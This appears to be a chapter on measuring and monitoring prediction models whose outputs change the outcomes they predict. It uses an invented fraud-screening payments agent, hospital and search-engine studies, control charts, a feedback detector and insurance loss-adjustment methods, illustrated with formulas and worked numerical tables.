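Most models always give the same prediction for the same features, which makes the effect of deployment hard to measure. Suppose the payments model predicted 10 frauds per 1,000 for every request in the high-risk group, and the group's rate after launch was 5. The agent may have halved the rate, or the rate may have fallen by itself. More data of the same kind can't show which happened, because nobody has seen the group's fraud rate under a different prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem affects every model without randomness unless the analyst can make further assumptions about how the outcomes arise.

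The paper identifies three solutions. One is to add random noise to the predictions, so that similar cases get different predictions. But the company can then anticipate the effects of a new model only if its predictions fall within the range already tried.

An analyst can also measure how far predictions move outcomes when the deployed model is more complex than the direct link between features and outcomes. For example, if the underlying risk rises in a straight line with the size of the payment but the model's predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. This works only if the analyst is right about the straight line, the prediction's effect is proportional to the size of the prediction, and that effect adds to the underlying risk.

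The last method uses jumps in the AI's output. When the output is a category, such as hold or don't hold, cases just above and just below the threshold are nearly identical but get different treatment, so a sudden difference in their outcomes measures the effect of the decision. Away from the threshold, the estimate again depends on assuming that the two effects add together. This is the most natural option for the payments agent, but fraudsters could spoil it by keeping their payments just below the threshold, because the requests on either side would no longer be alike.

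To test the approach, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took 200,000 US census records and simulated incomes that depended partly on a prediction. They trained the second model on data produced under one predictor and tested it on data produced under a very different one. When none of the three conditions held, including the prediction increased the errors. When any one of them held, the second model did as well as one trained directly on the new data, and even a small amount of noise was enough to achieve this.

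These experiments show that the method works when its assumptions are true, but not how often they are true, because the researchers built the feedback into the data themselves. The basic method also assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else, which fails when a blocked fraudster moves on to another customer. Still, recording predictions takes almost no effort and a company can't reconstruct them reliably years later, so it makes sense to log every score, threshold and action from the first day, along with the probabilities used in any randomisation.

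### Estimating the feedback from two retraining steps

In July 2026, Hardt showed that ordinary retraining can reveal the feedback without any deliberate randomness. The result assumes a simple model:

$$\text{average outcome} = s + b \times \text{prediction}.$$

Here s is the stable part of the outcome, which doesn't depend on the deployed model (in the earlier formula, s meant severity). The feedback coefficient b is how much the average outcome changes when the prediction rises by one unit. It is negative when predictions lead to prevention.

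Call the first model's prediction for a group q₀. The company deploys it, records the outcomes and fits a new model to them, which predicts q₁. It then deploys that model and repeats the process to get q₂. With enough data, each new prediction equals the average outcome under the previous model:

$$q_1 = s + b\,q_0, \qquad q_2 = s + b\,q_1.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes s, which gives

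$$b = \frac{q_2 - q_1}{q_1 - q_0}, \qquad s = q_1 - b\,q_0.$$

In the invented example, the first model predicts 10 frauds per 1,000 for the high-risk group. Half of the fraud stops, so the refitted model predicts 5. The agent then holds fewer requests, some of the fraud returns, and the next refit gives 7.5. So b = (7.5 − 5)/(5 − 10) = −0.5 and s = 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Raising the prediction by 1 per 1,000 therefore lowers fraud by 0.5 per 1,000. If the agent holds nothing when the model predicts zero, s is the risk without action, and the company has found it without an untouched sample. The calculation works even if repeated retraining would never settle.

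The company can repeat the calculation for each group of cases, since b may differ between groups. If the developers add a penalty of δ times the squared prediction when fitting the model, b equals the ratio multiplied by (1 + δ).

The calculation goes wrong if the fraud rate has an outside trend. If s changes from s₀ to s₁ between the two releases while b stays the same, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{b} = b + \frac{s_1 - s_0}{q_1 - q_0}.$$

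In the table, the true b is always −0.5. Risk without action starts at 10 per 1,000, then stays the same, falls by a quarter or rises by a quarter.

| True risk without action after the first refit | Rate at the second refit | Estimated b | Estimated s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 10 |
| 7.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12.5 | 10 | −1 | 15 |

In the second row, the agent appears to have no effect on fraud, so a manager might switch it off and see fraud rise from 5 to 7.5 per 1,000. The error is largest when successive models are similar, because the formula then divides the trend by a small number. Hardt acknowledges that if there is drift over time, the ratio can't isolate b unless the analyst knows more about how s and b change.

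Chance also affects the estimate of b. If each refit uses 10,000 requests from the group, the two refits include about 50 and 75 frauds, and the standard error of b is about 0.2. The estimate is then precise enough to suggest that the agent prevents some fraud, but not to tell whether b is −0.3 or −0.7.

The straight-line assumption is doubtful for an agent with a hard threshold. Suppose the agent holds requests only from groups with a predicted rate above 8 per 1,000. When the prediction is 10, it stops half the fraud and the rate falls to 5. When the prediction is 5, it holds nothing and the rate returns to 10. The fitted rates are then 10, 5 and 10, as in the last row of the table, although there is no outside trend. The formula gives a risk without action of 15, but the true risk is 10. Comparing s with the rate before launch would show that something was wrong, but not whether a trend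 or the threshold caused it.

Running two models at once avoids the trend problem. If the company randomly assigns half of its accounts to the model that predicts 10 and half to the one that predicts 5, an outside trend affects both halves equally. With the original numbers, their fraud rates in the same month would be 5 and 7.5 per 1,000 requests, which gives b = −0.5. The second half would have 2.5 more frauds per 1,000 requests, but every account would still get some screening.

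### A field measurement in online search

Researchers have used randomisation of this kind to measure how far search engines steer their users. *Performative Power* (2022) defines performative power as the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform could cause by acting differently. It takes an early estimate from a study of search advertising. In that study, moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, an increase of 21%.

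For their experiment in *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) asked 85 volunteers to install a browser extension that could rearrange search pages before they appeared. For each new search, the extension randomly chose between the normal page and six alternatives, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the ads. If someone repeated a search, it kept the same arrangement. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, and test users didn't seem to notice them. Between September 2023 and January 2024 the extension recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers analysed 45,625 of these, leaving out each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour.

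On Google, the top result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place, a loss of 44%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. In the 3.2% of searches where Google shows a shopping box, adding ads and boxes to the page and moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 66%, compared with a page without ads or boxes.

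On average, whichever result came first got the most clicks, so a developer who checked any of these rankings against clicks would have found the most popular result at the top. But quality still mattered, because Google's original first choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did there.

The evidence that position affects clicks is strong, because the researchers randomised position during people's everyday searches. The exact percentages are less certain for other users, because the researchers had contacted the volunteers personally. The European Commission reported a similar effect size for a two-place drop in the UK, which is somewhat reassuring. The Bing results are based on only about 600 searches.

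The experiment measures an immediate reaction. It assumes that a changed page doesn't affect how people behave in later searches, which is reasonable for small, unnoticed changes. If a search engine permanently put worse results first, users might learn to look further down or switch to a competitor. Measuring that would require showing the same people the same ranking for months. A payments company must also choose how long to run its experiment, because a week-long experiment can show how many frauds the agent stops but will end before most fraudsters have changed their methods.

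## Monitoring when prevention hides the harm

In the invented payments example, the model predicts 100 frauds among 10,000 requests from the high-risk group. The agent holds 500 of these requests, including 50 frauds, and lets through the other 9,500, including the other 50 frauds. The company records only the frauds that went through, so the model appears to have predicted twice as many as there were, although it was right about how many would have occurred if the agent had held no requests.

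Separating the held requests from the 9,500 that went through explains the gap. Suppose the model's predictions for the 9,500 also add up to 50 frauds. Predictions and records then agree for those requests, and the whole discrepancy comes from the held ones. If the model had overestimated every risk by a factor of two, only 25 frauds would have been recorded among the requests that went through.

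The model's ranking seems to get worse too. Analysts usually measure ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. Suppose the score only separates the high-risk group, which sends one in nine requests, from everyone else, whose fraud rate is 1 per 1,000 requests. The AUC is 0.72 before launch and falls to 0.64 once the agent halves fraud in the high-risk group. A manager who saw only these figures might replace a model that was working.

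### How a harmful model can look accurate

Monitoring can also miss real harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

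Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months, and the model's AUC is 0.65. After the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, only 20 of them survive that long, and the AUC rises to 0.75. The extra deaths are all among patients the model already expected to do badly, so its predictions now separate survivors from non-survivors better.

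The formal result covers a simple case with one two-valued feature, one treatment, and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or nobody. The new rule treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if outcomes get worse for some group. They prove that a model can be both. If a treatment helps everyone at least a little, giving it only to patients with a good prognosis never lowers the AUC. This policy is harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone and beneficial if it used to treat nobody.

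The signs are different for a fraud screen, where nobody held requests before launch and the agent now holds the risky ones. Under the same assumptions, a fall in AUC means the screen helped and a rise means it did harm. The conditions for harm don't depend on the model's accuracy on old data, so an excellent validation result before launch doesn't rule out harm. In numerical experiments with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

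The second result is that, in this set-up, a model that is calibrated both on the old data and after deployment cannot have changed anyone's outcome. Calibration on the old data means that each group's prediction equals its old outcome rate, and calibration after deployment means that it equals the new rate. The two rates are then equal, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no effect on the group. Someone who wants a risk model to prevent harm should therefore expect its calibration to get worse.

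A model that stays calibrated in practice may still be useful, because the theorem assumes that nothing else changes. Prevention can cancel out a rise in outside fraud, as in the earlier example, so that the model looks calibrated throughout.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling error worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10%, so the patient dies. After several years of this, a retrained model predicts 0% for such patients. The records then contain no evidence that ECMO could have saved any of them, even if the technology has since improved.

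### Evidence from hospitals

An earlier simulation suggests that hospital data could deteriorate quickly. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) used records of 130,000 intensive-care patients from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. To simulate prevention, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues changed the recorded outcome from harm to no harm for a share of the patients a model had correctly flagged. The percentages in the table come from ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), and the before-and-after values come from the preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022).

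| Scenario | Loss, as a share of the original value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | 9% to 39% of specificity | 0.44 to 0.27 |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | 8% to 15% of specificity | 0.63 to 0.54 |
| A hospital uses both models at once | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy | 0.49 to 0.35 |

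With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors with a false alarm rose from 56% to 73% in the worst case. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, therefore fell from 44% to 27%. Acting on one model's prediction also changes the patient's condition, which can make the other model's prediction out of date. Effective accuracy accounts for this by measuring the share of predictions that are both correct and still valid.

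The second scenario matters for anyone who runs several models. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed soon after a kidney injury, so a model that prevents kidney injuries also changes the data for a model that predicts deaths. The developers of the second model might not know the first exists.

The 39% loss is surprisingly large given that only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death. Prevention may not explain all of it, because the main simulations also include neglect, in which 1% of the patients correctly classified as safe die because staff pay them less attention. These deaths look like low-risk cases, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more survivors. Results also fluctuated between rounds of retraining, and averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48, a loss of 20%. The direction of the change is more convincing than its exact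 size. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect when prevented deaths enter the data as evidence of safety.

Studies of models in real use are harder to interpret. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) follows a model that predicts death after surgery. The model's AUC was slightly but significantly lower in live use than in the original study, and doctors recorded interventions they had made because of its output. Successful interventions would lower the AUC. But the original data included outpatients, while the new study covered only inpatients. Outpatients are usually at low risk and easy to rank, so leaving them out could lower the AUC without any prevention. Doctors also used the tool in only some cases.

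*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reviews a test of a widely used commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays. The model had an AUC of 0.63 and flagged only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment could produce disappointing results like these. Suppose that 100 patients would have developed sepsis without the model and that it flagged 80 of them. Doctors would have to prevent 70 of those 80 cases, leaving 10 flagged and 20 unflagged, to bring the recorded share down to 33%. That seems like far too many cases for doctors to have prevented, so the model was probably just poor.

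The other case is TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis. Among 6,877 patients who met the criteria for sepsis in a study at five hospitals, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours. The study measured deaths rather than prediction errors, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know. But nobody randomised how quickly staff responded, and wards that respond quickly may give better care in other ways.

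A cluster-randomised trial would give a clearer answer. It gives the model to randomly chosen hospitals or teams and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They also suggest recording how often staff follow the model's recommendations, which is simpler than running a trial. Prevention can't explain a large fall in accuracy if staff rarely act on the alerts, but it might if they nearly always do.

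### Comparing like with like

The simplest way to monitor a model is to check its predictions only where nobody acted on them, as with the 9,500 requests above. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) works out when this is valid. Untreated patients are mostly low-risk, and their mix of risk levels changes as doctors come to trust the model, so any average over them, such as the overall error rate, changes too. If the payments company lowers its threshold and holds more requests, the fraud rate among the remaining requests falls, even though neither the model nor the fraudsters have changed.

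The solution is to compare the predicted risk at each score with the observed rate of harm among untreated cases with that score. If staff also consider another factor when deciding which cases to treat, such as the customer's country, the analyst makes the comparison separately within each country. When the model gives only a yes or no, the equivalent measures are the positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that prove harmful) and the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged cases that prove harmless).

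This works under either of two conditions. The first is that, among cases with the same score and recorded features, the decision to act is unrelated to any remaining differences in risk. The untreated cases then represent all cases with that score. A hard threshold satisfies this condition for scores below it, but above it the company would still need to leave a random sample of cases untreated.

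The second condition allows staff to use information that the records leave out, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose reviewers phone customers and hold the requests that sound suspicious. Among requests with a predicted risk of 10%, those the reviewers let through might have a fraud rate of 7%. If that rate later rises to 9%, the company can conclude that the underlying risk has risen by 2 percentage points, even though it can't tell whether the 10% prediction was right. But if reviewers have become less careful, the same rise would be misleading.

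The companion paper, *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024), shows how preventive care can distort predictive values. Its example is a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days, used where doctors can book follow-up appointments for high-risk patients. Among the patients who don't get an appointment, the positive predictive value looks too low and the negative predictive value looks too high, because doctors have picked out the riskier patients both from those the model flagged and from those it didn't.

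*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) finds instead that prevention leaves the negative predictive value unchanged. The two results are compatible because Ansari and colleagues count every patient without an alert, treated or not, and assume that the model affects care only through its alerts.

They also derive a correction for the positive predictive value (PPV):

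$$\text{PPV}_{\text{without action}} = \text{PPV}_{\text{recorded}} - \frac{\Delta}{a},$$

where a is the share of cases that the model flags and Δ is the change in the overall rate of harm that the model causes. In the payments example, the company records no fraud among held requests, so the recorded PPV is zero. The agent holds 5% of requests and lowers the fraud rate from 10 to 5 per 1,000, so Δ is −0.005. The corrected PPV is 0 + 0.005/0.05 = 10%, which matches the 50 frauds among 500 held requests.

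Δ is hard to find. The company could assume that the fraud rate without the agent is still 10 per 1,000, as it was before launch. If that rate has fallen to 7.5, the held requests contained 25 frauds and the true PPV is 5%, half the calculated figure. Ansari and colleagues avoid this assumption by estimating the effect of the treatment separately and multiplying it by the change in how many patients receive it. In their simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the truth while the recorded PPV was off by about 65%. This method is useful in medicine, where trials often measure treatment effects. It doesn't help the payments company much, because the effect of holding a request depends on how likely it was to be fraudulent, which is what the company wants to find out.

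### Control charts

A company that checks its model every week will eventually see a bad week by chance. Control charts, which factories have long used to catch faulty production, allow for this. A common type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions. A simple version is

$$C_t = \max_{k \le t}\left|\sum_{i=k}^{t}(y_i - p_i)\right|,$$

where y is 1 if case i ended in harm and 0 if it didn't, and p is the probability that the analyst expected. The sum includes only untreated cases. It starts from whichever case k gives the largest total, because nobody knows when a change began. The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit.

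Feng and colleagues set the limits by simulating outcomes many times from the scores actually received, as if nothing had changed. They choose limits that produce false alarms in, say, 10% of these simulations. Because the limits depend on the actual scores, they adjust when doctors start treating different patients. The full method also tracks whether the errors vary with the score and allows for uncertainty about how well calibrated the model was at the start.

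If fraud rose by half in the payments example, the 9,500 requests that the agent lets through would contain about 75 frauds instead of 50. Chance alone typically moves this count by about 7, so an excess of 25 would be easy to detect.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea after an anaesthetic. They trained the model on data up to May 2019 and started monitoring in December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed who had surgery and how healthy they were. The chart could not show which change was responsible. Because the test used old records, it shows that the method can detect a change among untreated patients, but not how well it works when doctors respond to the model.

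The readmission study uses simulations to compare several criteria that trigger an alarm when violated. The first requires average predictive values to stay above a minimum, the second requires this within each subgroup, and the third requires that no subgroup's predictions be overconfident by more than a set amount. The third consistently raised the alarm fastest among the methods that accounted for doctors' interventions, although its results are harder to explain to a manager. A naive chart that ignored the interventions was erratic. It gave the earliest alarm when risk rose for all patients, but only because the recorded predictive value had already dropped at launch. In other cases it was among the slowest.

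Randomising treatment produced more treated patients, which sped up detection when the change affected that group. It also left fewer untreated patients, so changes affecting them took longer to detect. A company that wants to detect a rise in the fraud that would occur without intervention should therefore consider how many requests it will leave alone, as well as whether it chooses them at random.

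### Why a better model is harder to check

A better model leaves less harm among the untreated cases, which are the ones the chart uses. Suppose the payments company improves its agent so that it stops 90 of the 100 frauds instead of 50, and only 10 get through. If fraud rises by half, the company will see about 15. Chance typically moves this count by about 3, so the company could easily dismiss the increase. It would need five times as many requests to detect the rise as reliably as before.

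Doctors' trust in a model can also delay the detection of its errors. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors with low, medium and high trust in a model whose predictions went wrong mainly for high-risk patients. The more the doctors relied on the model, the longer the monitoring chart took to signal a problem, because they treated nearly all the patients whose outcomes would have revealed it. An alternative method, which gave extra weight to the few untreated high-risk patients, never detected the problem when trust was high, even though the researchers supplied the exact weights.

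Frequent retraining can also delay an alarm, sometimes because it corrects the model before the chart reacts. In these simulations, it did so after a small change but was too slow to make much difference after a large one. A chart with no alarms could mean that the model is fine, that retraining keeps repairing it, or that there is too little data to tell. Before relying on a chart, the company should calculate how large a rise in fraud the chart could detect in a month.

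### Telling self-caused drift from outside drift

An alarm shows that something changed but not whether the model caused it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing for this by deliberately changing the predictions. Its detector, CheckerBoard, temporarily replaces the model with a fixed pattern that divides a feature, such as payment size, into bands and labels alternate bands "fraud" and "not fraud", whatever the evidence. It swaps the labels each time a set number of cases has passed.

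If predictions influence which cases arrive, some kinds of case will become more or less common depending on their current label, and the pattern will reverse after each swap. Drift from outside causes should not follow this schedule. The detector compares the mix of cases at the start and end of each period, and tests whether it changed differently where the labels were right than where they were wrong.

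The researchers tested this on artificial data, with 100,000 cases in each run. When the feedback was self-negating, as a good fraud screen's should be, the detector found strong feedback in at least 94% of runs, moderate feedback in half and the weakest in almost none. It detected more when the periods between swaps were longer, because the feedback had more time to build up. When there was no feedback, the detector still reported some in up to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. That is far above the 1% their statistical test should allow, though the researchers consider it low.

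Conventional drift detectors did not solve the problem. ADWIN found feedback more reliably than CheckerBoard when monitoring a simple threshold model, but it can't distinguish feedback from outside drift. DDM looks for rising errors and missed the feedback every time. The feedback in these experiments was self-fulfilling, so it could make the model more accurate.

CheckerBoard has trouble when sudden outside changes happen more often than the swaps, or when a cluster of cases drifts from one band into the next during a single period. It also works less well if the ordinary model keeps handling some of the cases. Detection dropped noticeably once the threshold model handled a quarter of them. The test is best run around launch, because the feedback may later settle and leave no further change to detect.

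The detector also failed on the data most like the payments example. The tests added artificial feedback to real records of water quality, loans and credit-card payments. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loans, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed at every strength for the credit-card data because only 0.172% of payments were fraudulent, close to the invented company's overall rate of 0.2%. With so little fraud, only about one in six of the 100-case windows that the detector compares contains any.

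The detector also has to make deliberate mistakes. A payments agent that followed the pattern could hold about half of all legitimate requests, which no company would accept. A milder version would switch on randomly chosen dates between two thresholds that the company is willing to use, keeping each in place long enough for fraudsters to adapt. If fraud rises and falls with the switches, the agent is probably causing the change.

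### Matching symptoms to checks

The same symptom can have different causes, some unrelated to prevention. Feng and colleagues list several for the hospital model. For example, doctors may consult it only for difficult cases, or may be more likely to readmit a patient because the model predicted readmission. The table applies these points to a system like the invented payments agent.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
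|---|---|---|
| Recorded harm is well below the predictions, mostly at high scores | The system prevents harm; the model overestimates risk; people report less | Compare predictions with outcomes at the same score where nobody acted, using an untouched sample above the threshold; check for changes in reporting rules |
| Predictions match outcomes as well as they did before launch | The system has no effect; prevention and a rise in outside risk cancel out; actions make the predictions come true | Compare outcomes for randomly chosen accounts or teams with and without the system |
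| AUC falls after launch | The system prevents harm among high-risk cases; the model has deteriorated; the mix of cases has changed | Measure AUC on an untouched sample; compare the mix of cases before and after |
| AUC rises after launch | The model suits the new cases better; the new policy makes outcomes worse for high-risk cases | Compare outcomes for the group whose treatment changed with a randomised control group |
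| More harm at the same score among cases that nobody acted on | Outside risk has risen; people have adapted to the system; staff have changed which cases they act on | Look for the same rise at firms without the system; see whether harm follows random switches of threshold; review the log of staff decisions |
| Reviewers confirm nearly every flagged case as harmful | The model is accurate; reviewers defer to the score | Ask other reviewers to judge a sample without seeing the score |
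| The control chart raises no alarm for months | Nothing has changed; retraining keeps correcting the model; too few untreated cases remain | Calculate the smallest change that the chart could detect; run an old version of the model on the new data |

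## Bringing old loss data up to date as insurers do

A control chart can show that losses have changed, but a company also needs to forecast them, and most of its data will come from before the change. Insurers have this problem whenever they set a price, because they sell a policy before they know what it will cost them. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook on insurance pricing for actuaries, describes an insurer that uses losses from 2011 to price one-year policies it will sell throughout 2015. The last of these policies runs until the end of 2016, so the losses they cover will happen, on average, around the end of 2015, four and a half years after those in the data.

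During those years prices rise, laws change and different people buy insurance. Some people may not have reported their losses from 2011 yet. Actuaries therefore adjust past losses before using them. They replace extreme events with a long-run allowance, estimate the losses that are still missing, restate the rest under current rules, and project the result forward. Werner and Modlin don't prescribe a fixed order, because the right order depends on how the actuary obtained each figure. Some catastrophe models, for example, already give losses at future prices. An actuary who adds their output to past losses and then applies a trend to the total will count inflation twice.

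### Extreme losses

An insurer that set prices from raw losses would raise them sharply after a year with a few huge claims and lower them after a year with none. Actuaries therefore cap large losses and replace the part above the cap with a long-run average. In the textbook's example, an insurer caps each claim at $1 million and divides the total amount above the cap by all remaining losses. Between 1996 and 2010, this ratio was zero in five of the years and reached 6.2% in 2005. It was 1.6% over the whole period, so the actuary multiplies each year's capped losses by 1.016.

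Using more years of data makes the average steadier but less relevant. Werner and Modlin suggest that 10 years may be enough for large house fires at a medium-sized insurer. For hurricanes and earthquakes, even 30 years may be too few, so insurers use simulations that engineers and meteorologists help to design. An AI developer has at most a few years of records, during which its system will have changed several times. It therefore has to base its allowance for extreme harm mainly on scenarios, such as the stress scenario that *R-BED* requires.

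The allowance also goes out of date faster than the rest of the estimate. The textbook shows this with five claims of $10,000 to $50,000 and a cap of $25,000. If every claim grows by 10%, the total below the cap rises by 3.5%, while the total above it rises by 31.3%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the worst AI incidents are becoming more expensive, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If that is right, an allowance based on older incidents will be too low, even if the typical incident has barely changed.

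### Losses that are still missing

The recorded losses for a given year keep growing after the year ends, because people report some losses late and others turn out to cost more than expected. Loss development is the adjustment for this growth. A common way to estimate it is the chain ladder method, which assumes that recent losses will grow in the same pattern as earlier ones. The textbook's example, in thousands of dollars, looks like this:

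| Recorded after | Losses from 2002 | From 2003 | From 2004 | From 2005 | From 2006 | From 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 1,000 | 1,030 | 1,061 | 1,093 | 1,126 | 1,159 |
| 27 months | 1,500 | 1,584 | 1,560 | 1,651 | 1,662 | |
| 39 months | 1,925 | 2,020 | 2,070 | 2,125 | | |
| 51 months | 2,145 | 2,209 | 2,276 | | | |
| 63 months | 2,190 | 2,240 | | | | |
| 75 months | 2,188 | | | | | |

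Each column follows the losses that happened in one year. The months count from the start of that year, so the top row gives the position three months after it ended. Losses from 2004 grew from 1,061 to 1,560 over the following twelve months, a factor of 1.47. The five factors for that step average 1.50, and the averages for the later steps are 1.30, 1.10, 1.02 and 1.00. Losses from 2007 still have all five steps ahead of them:

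$$1.50 \times 1.30 \times 1.10 \times 1.02 \times 1.00 \approx 2.19, \qquad 1{,}159 \times 2.19 \approx 2{,}538.$$

The insurer therefore knows about less than half of what 2007 will eventually cost. In the raw data, 2007 looks like the cheapest year, but the method estimates that it will be the most expensive.

The newest data on an AI system are the most relevant but the least complete. If a developer compares recorded harm from before and after a release too soon, the new version will tend to look safer, whether or not it is.

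A deployment can also change how quickly people report harm, which breaks the method's main assumption. In the invented payments example, suppose customers have usually reported 80% of fraud losses within three months of the end of the period. The development factor is then 1/0.80 = 1.25. If the company starts sending an alert for every payment, customers might report 90% by then. The correct factor would be 1.11, and the old one would overstate losses by 12.5%. Actuaries can restate the older figures as if claims had always moved at today's speed (the Berquist-Sherman method), but only if they know the speed has changed.

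Development factors can also be too low. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reports that cyber claims are shifting towards complex incidents involving third parties, which take longer to settle. Factors calculated from older claims that settled faster would then underestimate the final losses.

Rapid growth also makes the loss rate look too low when losses are reported late. Suppose the payments company handles 100,000 requests one month and 200,000 the next, with 2 frauds per 1,000 requests throughout, and customers report each fraud a month later. In the second month the company receives 200 reports and handles 200,000 requests, which looks like 1 fraud per 1,000. Werner and Modlin recommend matching claims to the exposure that produced them, so the company should divide the 200 reports by the previous month's 100,000 requests.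 The correction may be small for an established insurer, but for an AI product whose use doubles in a few months, it can be larger than any change in the underlying risk.

### Changed rules and changed behaviour

Past losses also depend on the rules in force at the time. In an example from Werner and Modlin, a home insurer lowers its limit for jewellery, watches and furs from $5,000 to $3,000. Applying the new limit to six past claims reduces their total by 27.3%, from $21,250 to $15,450. This is the direct effect, which follows mechanically from the new rule. The insurer could not do the same calculation for an increase to $6,000, because its records show no more than $5,000 per claim. A company that wants to let an AI agent approve larger payments has the same problem, since its records contain no losses above the old limit.

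The indirect effect comes from people changing their behaviour in response. Customers who find the $3,000 limit too low may buy a separate policy for their jewellery. If that policy pays first, the home insurer's losses fall by more than 27.3%.

Behaviour can also add to the direct effect. Workers' compensation insurance replaces part of the wages of people injured at work. If a state raises the share from 60% to 65%, payments for the same injuries rise by 65/60 − 1 = 8.3%. But more workers may now file claims, and claimants may return to work more slowly. Werner and Modlin say that this is hard to quantify accurately and may require the actuary's judgement. If 5% more workers claimed and each stayed off work 5% longer, the total increase would be 1.083 × 1.05 × 1.05 − 1, or about 19%, and more than half of it would come from the part that the actuary had to judge.

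The distribution map makes the difference between the two effects precise. Let h₀ and h₁ be the cost of a case under the old and new rules, and let D(θ₀) and D(θ₁) be the distributions of cases that each set of rules produces. Then

$$\text{change in average loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_0)}\big[h_1(Z) - h_0(Z)\big]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_1)}\big[h_1(Z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_0)}\big[h_1(Z)\big]}_{\text{indirect effect}}$$

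An analyst can often calculate the direct effect before the change, because it needs only old cases and the new rules. The indirect effect depends on D(θ₁), which nobody can observe until people have had time to respond. Replaying old requests through a new version of an AI system therefore measures only the direct effect. It shows which requests the new version would have handled differently, but those requests came from people who were using the old version.

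Randomising the change, as the Mexican bank did with its interest rates, is the best way to measure an indirect effect. Failing that, analysts can compare people affected by a change with people who are not. In another of the textbook's examples, a state lowers the maximum weekly benefit from 100% to 83.3% of the average wage, which affects only the 23 best-paid workers out of 100. The direct effect is a 4.1% fall in total benefits. If those 23 workers then start returning to work sooner and the other 77 don't, the lower maximum is the likely reason.

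Even established fields sometimes lack such evidence. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on insuring electricity networks and finds little empirical or actuarial support for claims about how insurance and operators' decisions affect each other. It also cites work on disaster insurance suggesting that incentives to take precautions work better when the insurer can observe the precautions and reflect them in its terms. An AI company has an advantage here because it can often see directly whether users check the system's output.

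Actuaries also have to work out how much of the old data already falls under the new rules. In one of the textbook's examples, a law that raises losses by 5% takes effect on 15 August 2010. The law applies to about half of that quarter's losses if it covers every accident from that date, but to only about 3% if it covers only policies sold from that date. Releasing a new AI feature to customers gradually creates the same problem, so the company should record when each customer received it.

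### Trends in frequency and severity

Even when records are complete and rules stay the same, losses drift as prices, technology and habits change. Actuaries usually estimate an annual rate of change, g, by fitting a curve to several years of data. They then multiply past losses by (1 + g)^t, where t is the number of years from the average loss date in the data to the average loss date in the forecast period.

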